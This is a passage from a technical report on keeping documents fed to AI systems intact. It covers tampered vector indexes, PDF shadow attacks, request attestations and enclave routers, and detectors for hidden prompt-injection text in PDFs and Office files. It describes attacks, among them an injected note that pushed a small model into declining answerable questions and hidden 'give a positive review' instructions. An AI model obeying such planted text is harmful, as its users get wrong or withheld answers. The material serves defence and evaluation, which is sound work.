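The first row allows only for the difference between the two computers, and the last allows for 8-bit arithmetic. (The researchers calibrated the last tolerance on MiniLM, so the BGE-M3 figures show what would happen if someone applied it there too.)

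Each percentage counts questions that an attacker could target one at a time, so a single altered index might not capture all of them. The table also excludes questions for which the right passage did not rank first before the index was altered, which were 22% of questions with BGE-M3 and 30% with MiniLM.

Across five collections, up to 5.5% of questions remained open to attack even at the strictest tolerance. Most of these cases involved exact duplicates, where replacing one copy with another does no harm. Without duplicates, the highest figure was 1.2%. A company's contracts may be more vulnerable than Wikipedia because many come from the same template. Two agreements that differ only in the number of days are likely to have very similar vectors, even though that number is what the office manager needs to know.

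### Compressed indexes

Many vector databases compress their vectors to save memory. A common method, *product quantisation*, cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a *codebook* of standard pieces. The vector rebuilt from these numbers is only an approximate copy of the original.

An audit that compares this compressed copy with a freshly computed vector has to tolerate the compression error. In Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's tests, the largest error from product quantisation alone was 23 to 40 degrees, depending on the collection and model. By the margin law, an audit that tolerates errors this large leaves 99.7% to 100% of questions open to attack. Rounding each number to 8 bits instead gives a largest error of about half a degree, and an audit that tolerates that leaves 2% to 15% open.

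The researchers then attacked a product-quantised index of 57,638 financial documents, built with FAISS, a widely used search library. For each of 60 questions, they took an irrelevant document that ranked between 11th and 60th and changed the codes that store its vector to bring it closer to the question. They then undid the least useful changes until the vector passed the audit. All 60 altered vectors passed, and the irrelevant document ranked first for 25% of the questions.

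The attack's 25% success rate is compatible with the margin law's figure of nearly 100%, which applies to an attacker who can use the nearest rival and turn its vector by any permitted amount. This attack started with a more distant document and could use only codebook entries. It also used a simple search for good codes, so a better search might succeed more often. With 60 targets, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 16% to 37%.

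### The effect on answers

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested whether a wrong passage leads to a wrong answer by running a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the Raspberry Pi with 100 answerable questions. They added a note stating that the requested information was not in the collection, and gave it a vector that would place it among the top three passages unless the check rejected it. The note's text was the same every time.

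Without an attack, the model answered 75% of the questions correctly and declined 13%. When the check tolerated 25.3 degrees, the note reached the model for 94% of the questions, and the model answered 39% correctly and declined 50%. With a cosine tolerance of 0.999, the note reached the model for 2% of the questions, and the model answered 74% correctly. Promoting one particular unrelated passage takes a much larger turn than promoting the nearest rival, so 0.999 protects much better against this attack than the earlier table suggests.

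The fall from 75% to 39% is due to the note as well as the vector. The note contained an instruction to the model, and the researchers assumed that a reviewer had approved it. A larger model might have ignored the instruction when the right passage was also present. An attack using last year's agreement would need no instruction, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Comparing codes exactly

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose checking compressed indexes by comparing codes instead of angles. The verifier computes a vector from the text, compresses it with the index's codebook, and requires the stored codes to match the result.

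This works because compression removes most rounding differences. Suppose a format rounds each number to the nearest 0.01. If the publisher's software computes 0.1234567 and the verifier's computes 0.1234569, both store 0.12. Numbers near a rounding boundary can still differ. If the verifier gets 0.1249999, an honest publisher could have got 0.1250001, which rounds to 0.13 instead of 0.12. The verifier accepts either value for such an entry but then overwrites it with its own, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing the other value.

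In tests on three platforms, a check that required an exact match accepted about 99% of honest MiniLM vectors and about 91% of honest BGE-M3 vectors in the 8-bit format. It accepted all of them once it treated numbers within a few millionths of a boundary, or less, as ambiguous. The method also caught all 60 altered vectors from the FAISS attack. It worked best with product quantisation, which had made the angle audit useless, because the coarse codes matched exactly for at least 99.995% of honest vectors.

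A verifier that has computed every vector could use its own and discard the publisher's, which gives the same protection. Comparing them first can also reveal that someone tampered with the index.

Recomputing the vectors is the main computational burden. The Raspberry Pi took 73 seconds for 1,745 short passages, and checking eight passages a second while the language model was running slowed it by 23% to 31%. A laptop's graphics processor took under two minutes to recompute MiniLM vectors for the 57,638 financial documents. At that rate, a million documents would take about half an hour. The larger BGE-M3 model would need about a day for the same number, which still seems practical for an occasional audit. Li and colleagues consider recomputing a whole collection too computationally demanding to do often, which may be true for the largest collections.

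The check assumes that the verifier has a trusted codebook and the same embedding model and settings as the publisher. It would be hard to use with a hosted embedding service that sometimes returns vectors 14.5 degrees apart for the same text. It doesn't cover the links between vectors that many large indexes use to speed up searches, and someone still has to protect the index after the audit. It was tested on only two models and English text. The researchers work for a company that develops software in this field, though they have released their code and data.

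### What VectorPin detects

Wanger's *VectorSmuggle* describes a different attack, in which an insider steals confidential data by hiding it in small changes to the vectors. An accomplice then recovers the data from a backup of the database. The insider wants searches to keep working normally so that nobody investigates. Statistical detectors caught many crude changes but did no better than chance against small rotations of the vectors.

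Wanger's defence, VectorPin, signs a record for each vector as soon as the embedding model produces it. The record contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector and the name of the model. Any later change to the vector breaks the match, however small the angle, and the check doesn't require anyone to recompute the vector. (The current VectorPin documentation describes version 2, whose records are incompatible with those of the version in the paper.)

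VectorPin would therefore detect a change made to the vector of last year's footnote inside the workshop's database. It would not detect a change made by a supplier's compromised pipeline before signing, because the record would then contain the hash of the altered vector. Wanger acknowledges this limit, and VectorPin's documentation also lists attackers who hold the signing key as out of scope. A company could use both methods, running VectorPin's quick check on every search and recomputing vectors when a new pack arrives.

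*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) and *Atlas* (2026) describe ways for a search provider to prove that its results follow from a fixed index, without revealing the index. Atlas takes 0.8 seconds to produce a proof for a standard test collection, and the customer can check it in 40 milliseconds. The proof covers only the search, so if the fixed index already contains the altered vector, the proof will correctly confirm that last year's footnote came first.

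Also, none of these methods checks whether the text in the index is correct. If an extractor has already changed "five days" to "fifteen days", the vector computed from the wrong text will still match it.

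## What hashes, signatures and signed receipts can prove

Suppose the supplier publishes the hash of the valve agreement, and the AI product displays the same hash after the office manager uploads her copy. The match doesn't prove that the model read what the supplier wrote. That conclusion depends on four steps, and only the first is reliable.

### From a matching hash to a matching meaning

1. The hashes match, so the two files have the same bytes.
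2. The bytes are the same, so the extracted text is the same.
3. The extracted text is the same, so the model receives the same input.
4. The input is the same, so it means what the page means to a person.

Matching hashes do establish matching bytes, provided that they come from a current function such as SHA-256. (Older functions are weaker. In 2017, researchers published two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash.)

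Files with identical bytes can still produce different text, because the text also depends on the extractor and its version. A company can prevent this by always using the same program, version and settings. That works for ordinary extractors but not always for vision models, whose output can vary from run to run, as it did in the DAISY Consortium's tests.

A hash of the extracted text doesn't prove what the model received if later software filters, splits, searches or shortens that text. *Beyond the Document* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a signed package that bundles a report with the data behind it. Rhodes and Kang work for the company that developed the format. For a package about Apple's finances, their hosted reader succeeded on all 40 questions about individual records, while a small offline reader failed all 40, although both had opened the same archive with the same hash. The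 offline reader also used a much weaker model, but Rhodes and Kang attribute the failure to its search, which could not pick the right record from many near-duplicates.

The last step, text extraction, is the hardest to repair. An extractor that turns the footnote's "five days" into "fifteen days" will make the same error on every copy of the file, so the hashes can match at every stage while the model gets the wrong deadline. Hashes can only compare data of the same kind. The office manager sees a rendered page and the model gets a string of characters, so the hashes of the page and the text would differ even if the extraction were perfect.

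Careful engineering can therefore make the second and third steps true, or at least checkable. The fourth requires comparing the text with the page.

### Deciding which differences to ignore

Hashing text also requires a canonical form, and the choice of form decides which differences the hash ignores. Let A be the sentence "Payment is due in 30 days." Let B be a sentence that looks identical but has a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, between the 3 and the 0. If h is the hash function, then:

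h(A) ≠ h(B)

Now let c be a rule that deletes zero-width spaces. Applying it to both sentences before hashing gives:

h(c(A)) = h(c(B))

A person would consider this difference harmless, but it could make a keyword search for "30" miss sentence B. The system should therefore send the model the cleaned text, c(B), and not only hash it. If it hashes the cleaned text but sends the original, the matching hash is for text that the model never received.

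A stricter rule can do more damage. Let d be a rule that deletes every character outside the basic English set. It removes the zero-width space, but it also removes the long dash from the price table, so "1–99 valves" becomes "199 valves". Then:

h(d("1–99 valves")) = h(d("199 valves"))

Someone could replace the range with the number and the hashes would still match.

Designers of real systems make this choice case by case. The documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a programming library for attaching signed records to text, describes two rules. For text that people copy and paste, the library converts everything to NFC, a Unicode form that stores an accented letter in one standard way. For source code and similar files, the standard hashes the raw bytes, because such files should not change on disk. NFC is a cautious choice that keeps both the long dash and the zero-width space, so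 A and B would still have different hashes.

### Signatures and shadow attacks

A hash on the supplier's website doesn't protect against someone who controls the website, because they can replace both the agreement and its hash. A signature solves this problem, since only the holder of the supplier's private key can produce it. But as Rhodes and Kang put it, a signature records what someone issued, and the statements inside the document can still be false.

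A signature also protects only the data it covers, which in a PDF may not be the whole file. The format lets people add comments or further signatures to a signed document, so that several parties can sign in turn. Software appends these additions after the signed bytes, so the original signature remains valid, and the PDF viewer has to check whether each addition is harmless.

Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, showed how to exploit that judgement. The attacker prepares a document with content that the signer cannot see. The signer reads the visible version and signs it. The attacker then appends data that changes what the viewer displays. The signed bytes have not changed, so the viewer reports a valid signature.

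The attacks came in three forms:

- *Hide*: a picture covers the real text until the attacker makes it disappear. In one example, a signer sees "Sign me to get the reward!" over the hidden words "You are fired!"
- *Replace*: the addition changes how existing content looks. A new font description can make one bank account number look like another.
- *Hide and replace*: the signed file already contains two versions of the content, and the addition switches from one to the other.

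Mainka and colleagues tested 29 PDF viewers and found 16 vulnerable, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader. Security Affairs' *Shadow attacks allow replacing content in signed PDF files* reports that Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released fixes, but many other vendors did not respond to the researchers. A complete fix is difficult because the attacks use features that the PDF standard permits. A viewer that warned about every addition would also warn about a legitimate second signature.

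With this method, a dishonest supplier could get the workshop's director to sign an agreement that shows ten days to reject a delivery, then produce a copy that shows five. A plain hash of the whole file would expose the change, because appending anything to the file alters the hash. But the workshop would need to have kept the signed copy or its hash.

Mainka and colleagues note that text copied from a page altered by the font attack still contains the original value. An extractor may therefore give the model the account number that the signer approved, while a person sees the attacker's number. The ingested content is then unsound, even though the attacker forged the page.

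### How AEX binds a request to its reply

A signed PDF protects the agreement on its way to the workshop, but not when the workshop's software sends the text to a model through an API router. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes adding a signed record, called an attestation, to the model's reply. It would let the user's software check which request the reply belongs to. In the simplest case, the exchange has four steps:

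1. The user's software adds a field to the request that asks for an attestation. The field can include a random value, called a *nonce*, and a rule for which parts of the request to protect.
2. The provider computes a hash of the protected parts as it received them. This is the *request commitment*.
3. The provider computes a similar hash of its reply and signs the two together.
4. The user's software computes both hashes from its own copies, compares them with the signed ones, and checks the signature.

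In slightly simplified form, the request commitment is:

request_commit = SHA-256("AEX-REQ-V1" ‖ JCS(BoundRequestInput(R, B, N)))

R is the request without the attestation field, B is the rule for what to protect, and N is the nonce. BoundRequestInput combines the protected fields of R with B and N in one object. JCS writes that object in a canonical form of JSON, the text format that most of these services use, so that spacing and field order don't affect the hash. The label at the front prevents anyone from passing off a hash made for another purpose as a request commitment. The symbol ‖ means joining the pieces end to end.

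If a router removes the footnote from the valve agreement, the provider's hash will differ from the one the workshop's software computes. The router can't forge a matching signed hash without the provider's key. It could delete the attestation, but the workshop's software would detect the omission. The software can also mark the attestation as required, in which case a service that can't supply one should return an error.

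Some changes on the way are legitimate, such as a tracking number added by a company's own gateway. Guan therefore lets the user's software protect the whole request, everything except named fields, or only named fields. The last option also records which named fields were absent, so if the software names the tools field but sends no tools, a router can't add any unnoticed. The choice needs care, because protecting only the model's name leaves the agreement unprotected.

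The nonce makes two identical requests produce different commitments. It can also help the software detect a reused attestation. Without a nonce, anyone who obtained the commitment to a short request could hash likely requests until one matched. The nonce reduces this risk, but in Guan's examples the attestation contains the nonce, so someone who has the whole attestation can still test guesses.

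Replies often arrive in small pieces, which AEX links in a chain:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Hᵢ is a hash of piece i's position and content, and the chain starts from the request commitment. If an intermediary deletes, adds or reorders a piece, the final value changes. A missing final attestation shows that the reply stopped early.

### Receipts for permitted changes

A trusted gateway may need to rewrite the request, perhaps to update an old setting. In AEX, the gateway then signs a *transformation receipt*, which contains its name and the commitments from before and after the change. The provider checks the receipts and includes them in its attestation. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the request the user sent to the one the provider ran.

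Guan states that AEX does not establish that an answer is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions or search results, that a particular model produced the reply, or that a permitted rewrite was correct or reasonable. A trusted gateway could delete the footnote and sign an accurate receipt for the deletion, and the chain would pass every check. Because an attestation signed by a dishonest router is worthless, the user's software also has to decide whose signatures to trust.

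A commitment to a request may also fail to cover the document text that the model reads. The request can contain a web address or the identifier of a stored file instead of the text. The commitment then covers only the address or identifier, and it will match even if the website sends the provider a different page. If the request contains the PDF itself, the commitment covers the PDF's data but not the text that the provider later extracts from it.

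Guan's prototype passed 60 automated tests, and the median time to check an attestation was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated provider, so they show that the design runs quickly but not how it would work across real companies. To protect against an untrusted router, the design also needs a signature from the provider or another party the user trusts, and providers have little reason to offer one unless customers ask.

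### The valve agreement, stage by stage

AEX receipts cover changes to requests, but the programs that prepare a document could issue receipts of the same kind. The table shows the valve agreement passing through such a system, where the clean-up program is an older tool that issues no receipt.

| Stage | Result | Hash | Signed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier signs the agreement | PDF file | h₀ | Supplier's signature on h₀ |
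| Extractor reads the file | Full text | h₁ | h₀ → h₁ |
| Clean-up removes clutter | Shorter text | h₂ | None |
| Search selects passages | Passages | h₃ | h₂ → h₃ |
| Application adds the question | Model input | h₄ | h₃ → h₄ |

The chain breaks between h₁ and h₂. The workshop can confirm that the extractor produced its text from the supplier's file and that the model input came from the text with hash h₂, but not that the second text came from the first. The clean-up program might have removed a page number, deleted the footnote, or loaded last year's agreement by mistake.

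Guan's rules treat a broken chain of receipts as a serious failure, in the same category as tampering. That is sensible for security but inconvenient in practice, because one old tool would trigger an alarm for every document, even if it only removed page numbers. If the company has kept the extracted text, an auditor can repair the chain by running the clean-up program on it again. If the result has hash h₂, that establishes the missing link without a receipt. This works only if the program always gives exactly the same output for the same input.

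Even a complete chain of receipts would not restore a footnote that the clean-up program had deleted. The receipts help an auditor investigate, because they identify the program that produced each version. The auditor still needs the versions themselves, and the system that Bertaglia and colleagues built keeps the output of every stage.

At the search stage, the hash of one passage has no visible relation to the hash of the whole text, but a *Merkle tree* can connect them. The software hashes each passage, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains. For a text of eight passages, someone who has one passage and three of the other hashes can recompute the final hash and confirm that the passage belongs to the text. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), which specifies a standard for signed records about a file's origin, uses Merkle trees to check sections of a video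 separately.

For the valve agreement, this would expose an invented or altered passage. It would not reveal that the search had left out the footnote. A passage cut off after "Payment is due in 30 days", just before the exception, would also pass, because the index contains the same cut-off passage.

### Routers in protected hardware

Receipts reveal a change after it has happened, while AEGIS, a design by Xie and colleagues, is meant to prevent a router from changing the text at all. Part of the router runs in an *enclave*, a protected area of the processor that the computer's owner can't read or modify. The user's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, so the rest of the router handles accounts and billing without access to the text.

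Before sending a request, the user's software asks for proof of which program is running. The hardware supplies a signed statement containing a hash of the program, called a *measurement*. The software compares this measurement with the expected one and sends the request only if they match.

The goal is a faithful relay. Let b be the request that the user sends and b′ the request that the provider receives. Let r be the provider's reply and r′ the reply that the user's software accepts. The design aims to make this probability negligible:

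Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r]

With AEGIS, the owner of the router can still make a request fail but can't get the user's software to accept an altered reply. In Xie and colleagues' tests, four kinds of attack worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds per request. Unlike AEX, AEGIS needs no cooperation from the provider.

The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the expected measurement. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. They also planted ten faults in the code to test whether AI coding agents could review it. One agent found eight and another found all ten. This is encouraging, but ten faults are a small test, and a real attacker would try harder to hide a fault.

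The design assumes that the provider and the model are honest, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. Its protection also ends at the provider, so an extractor that drops footnotes would still remove them from the valve agreement after it arrived intact.

A company could also run an extractor in an enclave. The measurement would then prove which version of the extractor had converted the file's bytes to text, as that step requires. But a PDF extractor is far longer than 851 lines, so confirming that it is harmless would take much more work. The extractor would also still make its usual errors.

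### Provenance records for documents

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an industry group best known for labelling photographs and AI-generated images. Its standard attaches a signed *manifest* to a file, which records who or what made the file and how it has changed. The standard also covers PDFs, and according to C2PA, version 2.3 added plain text documents in January 2026. The current version is 2.4, according to Fastly's *C2PA support enhancements available for all Image Optimizer customers*.

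The manifest contains a hash of the file. When the manifest is stored inside the file, the hash has to exclude the part containing the manifest, since a manifest can't contain a hash of itself. To check the file, a program recomputes the hash over the rest. According to an earlier edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a successful check shows only that the information belongs to this file, has the correct form and has not been tampered with. The reader still has to judge whether the information is good or bad.

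For the valve agreement, a manifest could show that the supplier issued the PDF. Like any signature, it doesn't cover the text an extractor makes from the PDF. The extractor could sign a new manifest that names the PDF as its source. This would act as a transformation receipt and have the same limits as one.

Ordinary office work can also remove a manifest. Microsoft (2026), in a help page updated on December 1, says that Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files created by its Copilot assistant can carry C2PA manifests. But the standard doesn't yet support the way people edit Office files together, so a manifest may be lost when someone edits the file, and converting the file to another format can also remove it. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Office adds a separate marker that survives editing, but it shows only that an AI-enabled version of Office was involved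 somewhere in the file.

Plain text has no separate place to store a manifest, the record that shows where the text came from. The documentation of Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three solutions: a tag in a web page, a block inside a comment, or a run of invisible characters at the end of the text. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, as intended, but a cautious ingestion path that removes hidden content to stop concealed instructions could delete the manifest too.

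### When a model reports a hash

The office manager might skip all this and ask the model for the hash of the agreement it received. If the model returns the right 64 characters, that may seem to prove it has the file.

In most systems the model can't determine a PDF's hash by reading the document, because the hash depends on every byte of the file and the model receives only extracted text or page images. If it gives a hash anyway, it may make up a plausible string. It may also copy the correct hash from the conversation if the office manager has pasted in the supplier's value and asked whether the two match.

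Even when a model has the text, a hash it computes without tools is poor evidence. SHA-256 processes each block of data in 64 rounds of arithmetic, and a single mistake would almost certainly change the result. A strong model might get it right for a short sentence, but the user would have to compute the hash herself to tell a careful calculation from a guess.

A reported hash is evidence only if a program computed it, and only about the data that program read. A coding agent can run a standard hashing tool on the PDF in its folder. If the result matches the original file's hash, the PDF arrived intact, but the agent may have answered from text that an extractor produced separately. If the model retypes the text into the hashing tool, it may correct a typo or drop an invisible character.

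The most useful place to compute the hash is in the software that assembles the model's input, just before it sends the request. That software has the exact text and can record the hash in a log or a signed receipt without involving the model. The office manager would also need a copy of that text, because she can't tell from a hash alone whether the text includes the footnote.

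## Comparing the extracted text with the visible page

Comparing the extracted text with the visible page can reveal that an extractor dropped the footnote from the valve agreement, which a hash can't do. Software can read the same file twice, once by extracting the text and once by drawing the page as an image and reading that. If the extracted text has "fifteen days" where the text read from the image has "five days", at least one is wrong. The check needs no trusted copy from the supplier, because both readings come from the file the workshop received.

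Comparing the extracted text with the visible page can't detect a file that was already wrong when the AI system received it. If a website sends the system a false page, both contain the same false text, so they match.

### A working comparison

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that looks for hidden instructions to AI systems in PDFs and web pages. It handles each block of text in four steps:

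1. Search the extracted text for phrases that resemble instructions to a model, such as "give a positive review".
2. If there is a match, draw the smallest area of the page that contains the block.
3. Run character recognition on that image.
4. List the words that are in the extracted text but not in the recognised text. If they overlap with the suspicious phrase, report it as hidden.

The small area matters because a page may also quote such an instruction openly. Recognising the whole page would then supply the missing words.

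The tool's check doesn't depend on how the author hid the text. It found the hidden instructions in all 26 of Murray's test files, which used white type, off-page text, blank fonts and several other methods. It also found hidden instructions in 113 real documents, mostly CVs and preprints, and raised no alarm on six documents whose instructions were visible. On 3,257 papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false (0.09%). It took 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

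The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in some accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, so the test doesn't show how many the tool missed.

The false-alarm rate is low largely because the first step skips any text that doesn't resemble an instruction. "Fifteen days" doesn't resemble one, so the tool would never check it against the page. Without that step, the tool would check every block, but any recognition error could then cause a false alarm. If the recognition program misreads one character in 1,000, a page of 3,000 characters has a 95% chance of at least one error.

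### Characters, words or claims

Comparing characters would therefore flag almost every page. Ignoring differences of one or two characters would prevent most of those alarms but would also hide a price of $9 that became $4.

Murray's tool compares sets of words instead, which can miss a change in their order. Let W(t) be the set of words in a text t. On the contract slide in Li's tests, the page reads "Contractor indemnifies Client" and some extractors return "Client indemnifies Contractor". Then:

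W(page) = W(extracted) = {client, contractor, indemnifies}

No word is missing, so the comparison detects no error. It would also miss a swap of the "30" and the "five" in the valve agreement.

Comparing pairs of neighbouring words catches the swap. The page contains "contractor indemnifies" and "indemnifies client", while the extracted text contains "client indemnifies" and "indemnifies contractor", so they have no pair in common. PARALLAX, the system for detecting cloaked web pages, similarly compares runs of five words. A check that takes order into account can also detect Liu and Ming's test page, which shows "ABC" and yields "CAB", although they write that no diff-based check could.

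The direction of the comparison also matters. Murray's tool looks for extracted words that are not on the page, so it would not detect a footnote missing from the extracted text. The table shows how the main options would handle four cases, assuming perfect character recognition.

| Comparison | "Five" becomes "fifteen" | Footnote missing | Clause reordered | Columns extracted in another order, meaning intact |
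|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted words absent from the page | Flagged | Missed | Missed | Ignored |
| Word sets, in both directions | Flagged | Flagged | Missed | Ignored |
| Word order | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | False alarm |
| Claims | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Ignored |

Comparing claims seems best in theory, but it requires a program that can tell whether two texts mean the same thing. In tests by Laban and colleagues, general-purpose measures, including a model acting as judge, did this poorly.

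### Choosing the page and the permitted differences

The comparison also depends on which program draws the page. Li describes a Word paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with the word "not" in a floating text box. One program may place the box between "is" and "valid", while another may place it elsewhere. Two people who open the file in different programs could read opposite statements, and an extractor's output could match one page but not the other.

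Recognition software can also detect text that a person can't see. Murray found that Tesseract, the program used in step three, could read very slightly off-white text on a white page. The hidden instruction would then appear in both the extracted text and the recognized text, so the two would match. Murray's tool blurs low-contrast areas before recognition to prevent this.

Some differences are harmless or even useful, such as image descriptions for blind readers or the invisible text that makes a scanned page searchable. Liu and Ming argue that the extracted text doesn't always have to match the rendered page, but that the system has to identify which differences are legitimate and block the rest.

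An attacker can exploit any difference that a checker permits. Li's checker ignores changes in the order of whole lines if the words stay the same, because legitimate slides often store their text out of order. If each word of "Contractor indemnifies Client" is in its own box and counts as a line, the checker also ignores a change to "Client indemnifies Contractor".

### Scanning a PDF for possible causes

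Rendering every page is slow, so Liu and Ming built a *static scanner* that doesn't render anything. It checks a PDF for structures that could make the extracted text differ from the page, such as replacement text, unpainted characters, switched-off layers and fonts with no ToUnicode table. On academic papers it took under 0.3 seconds per file on average, against over 20 seconds for rendering and character recognition. At those rates, checking all 4,722 papers in their test takes less than 24 minutes instead of more than 26 hours.

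Liu and Ming ran the scanner on those papers and on 5,000 PDFs from the web, all of which they treated as benign. A finding is high-confidence if the structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches one of their 25 known gaps. The table shows the percentage of files with a finding.

| Family | Web PDFs, any finding | Web PDFs, high confidence | Papers, any finding | Papers, high confidence |
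|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Semantic override | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hidden text | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Reading order | 1.53 | 0 | 3.08 | 0 |
| Font decoding | 0.24 | 0.24 | 6.81 | 6.81 |

The font findings are the main nuisance, appearing in about one paper in 15 because LaTeX software often leaves out the ToUnicode table. Liu and Ming checked 30 of them by hand, and all were harmless. Reading-order findings never reach high confidence, because columns and tables are ordinary parts of a page.

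The scanner's rules triggered on all 25 test files, but Liu and Ming had written the rules for the same gaps that the files tested. The result confirms that the rules work as intended, but gives little evidence of how well they would detect gaps nobody has found yet. The scanner also flagged five of seven files from another team's attack generator. It missed text in the file's metadata and zero-width characters, which it doesn't check for.

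Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose which files to examine more closely, not to block files. At most about 10% of the papers had any finding, based on the sum of the four families. Rendering only those papers would reduce the average time to about 2.3 seconds a paper (0.3 for scanning plus a tenth of the 20 for rendering), but any file that the rules don't recognise would go unchecked.

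Hidden-text filters such as OpenDataLoader's use similar rules, but they delete the text they match and catch fewer kinds of it. OpenDataLoader's filter removed 3 of the 11 kinds of hidden text, while the detector supplied with the attack generator recognised 6.

### Reconstructing the visible text of an Office file

Li's Prism works out what a person would see in an Office file and gives that text to the model. Most of this doesn't require drawing the page, because the format's specification fixes whether a sentence is hidden and how a number appears. For a file f, Li writes the reconstructed text as:

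C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

The formula works from the inside out. Prism collects the pieces of text and numbers in the file (*atoms*), removes those that the default view hides (*visible*), and applies the display formats to the rest (*display*). It then orders the pieces and joins them into one text. For the budget in Li's tests, *display* turns the stored 1,000,000 into 1,000. For the pump manual, *atoms* includes the footer with the pressure limit.

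The rules often depend on context. Prism deletes white text only if the page is white, because white text on a coloured page is readable. It includes a footer only if the document refers to it, because an unused footer can remain in the file without appearing on any page.

The specification leaves some layouts open to interpretation, including the floating "not". Prism sends these to a *render oracle*, which draws the document in both LibreOffice and Apple Quick Look and has a vision model read each image. If the two readings agree, Prism uses that order; otherwise, it marks the passage as ambiguous. Matching readings may still be wrong, since both programs may make the same mistake.

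Prism recovered the visible text of all 28 of Li's additional attack files, which covered hidden claims, missing footers or headers, number formats and hidden prefixes. The three models that got every answer wrong from ordinary extracted text gave no wrong answers from Prism's text. The oracle also recovered the correct order on all 14 test slides that had only one, including eight attacks. The two programs disagreed on one of 12 other slides with overlapping, rotated or clipped text, and Prism flagged it.

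These results are strong, but they come from Li's own files, and the 28 attacks use only mechanisms that Prism's rules cover. Prism doesn't yet reconstruct chart text or printed headers in spreadsheets.

The rules take about half a millisecond per document and the oracle about 12 seconds. In Li's survey of real files, about 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word files contained text boxes or drawings that might need the oracle. Running it only on those files would take an average of roughly half a second per spreadsheet and 2.5 seconds per Word file. Almost every presentation would take 12 seconds.

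Coding agents choose their own tools for opening files, so Prism can't always replace the extractor. It can also check another extractor's output against the text Prism reconstructs itself. In this mode it flagged 5 of 193 benign files, or 2.6%. Because the sample is small, the true rate for similar files could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. The files also came from a collection for testing Office software, which may not resemble a company's documents. The rate should be much higher for an extractor that drops footers, since 56% of the Word files in Li's survey had footers.

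### Training a detector

A developer can also train a program to recognise suspicious files from examples. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built a benchmark for this, CrackedPDFs, with 29,322 generated files, 9,774 of which contain a hidden instruction. The others are clean pages or harmless variants made from the same pages, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising that software has modified a file.

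Their best detector combines features of the PDF's drawing commands, such as the amount of off-page or tiny text, with the extracted words. They tested it on 2,919 files that it had not seen in training:

| | Detector raised an alarm | Detector raised no alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hidden instruction | 971 | 2 |
| No hidden instruction | 78 | 1,868 |

The detector missed 0.2% of the hidden instructions and raised false alarms on 4.0% of the other files. Judging by its reported accuracy on the modified files, nearly all of the false alarms were on harmless variants, and it wrongly flagged about 8% of those. It therefore still had some trouble telling harmful modifications from harmless ones.

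Detectors with less information did much worse. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the hidden instructions. The best detector that used only the drawing commands had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.96 for the combined detector. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it.

One simple word-frequency model got a perfect score because it had learned to rely on the fixed markers that the researchers had put around each hidden instruction to check their files. A real attacker wouldn't include these markers, so the score alone could wrongly suggest that the problem was solved.

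The combined detector also failed on acrostics, an unfamiliar kind of attack that spells out a message with the initial letters of words or lines. It rated the file with the hidden message as more suspicious than its harmless variant in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

The clean files were all one-page documents generated from 14 templates, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that the results extend to ordinary PDFs or to attackers who adapt to the detector. The only attacks in the benchmark are hidden instructions, so it doesn't test whether a detector would notice that "five days" had become "fifteen days".

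### How many alarms are real

Because most files are not crafted to mislead, even a false-alarm rate of 2.6% can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that one file in 1,000 is crafted to mislead and that the detector always catches it. The detector also flags 2.6% of the other 999 files, or about 26, so only one of its roughly 27 alarms is a real attack.

In general, if π is the share of files that are crafted, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is:

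πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to the rates above, again assuming one crafted file in 1,000 and no misses.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 files | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PhantomLint | 0.09% | 1 | 52% |
| Prism, checking mode | 2.6% | 26 | 4% |
| CrackedPDFs combined detector | 4.0% | 40 | 2% |
| Static scanner, fonts in academic papers | 6.8% | 68 | 1% |

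The detectors look for different things in different files, so this comparison is not a ranking. PhantomLint does well partly because it looks only for instructions. The rate of one crafted file in 1,000 is also an assumption. If one file in 100 were crafted, 28% of Prism's alarms would be real.

The calculation counts an alarm as false unless someone meant to deceive. Li therefore counts all five of Prism's flags as false alarms, but several of them marked real differences, such as text beyond the edge of a slide. The office manager would want to know about those, since accidental corruption can mislead her as badly as an attack. Real cases are much more common when accidental differences are included. In Li's survey, 7% of spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a displayed value.

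The time needed to check each alarm also matters. An alert that a file "may be unsafe" could take an hour to investigate, while one that shows "page: $1,000; extracted text: 1,000,000" takes a few seconds. When Prism replaces the extractor, it avoids most alerts because it supplies the visible value without anyone having to judge the author's motives.

### Reading every page as an image

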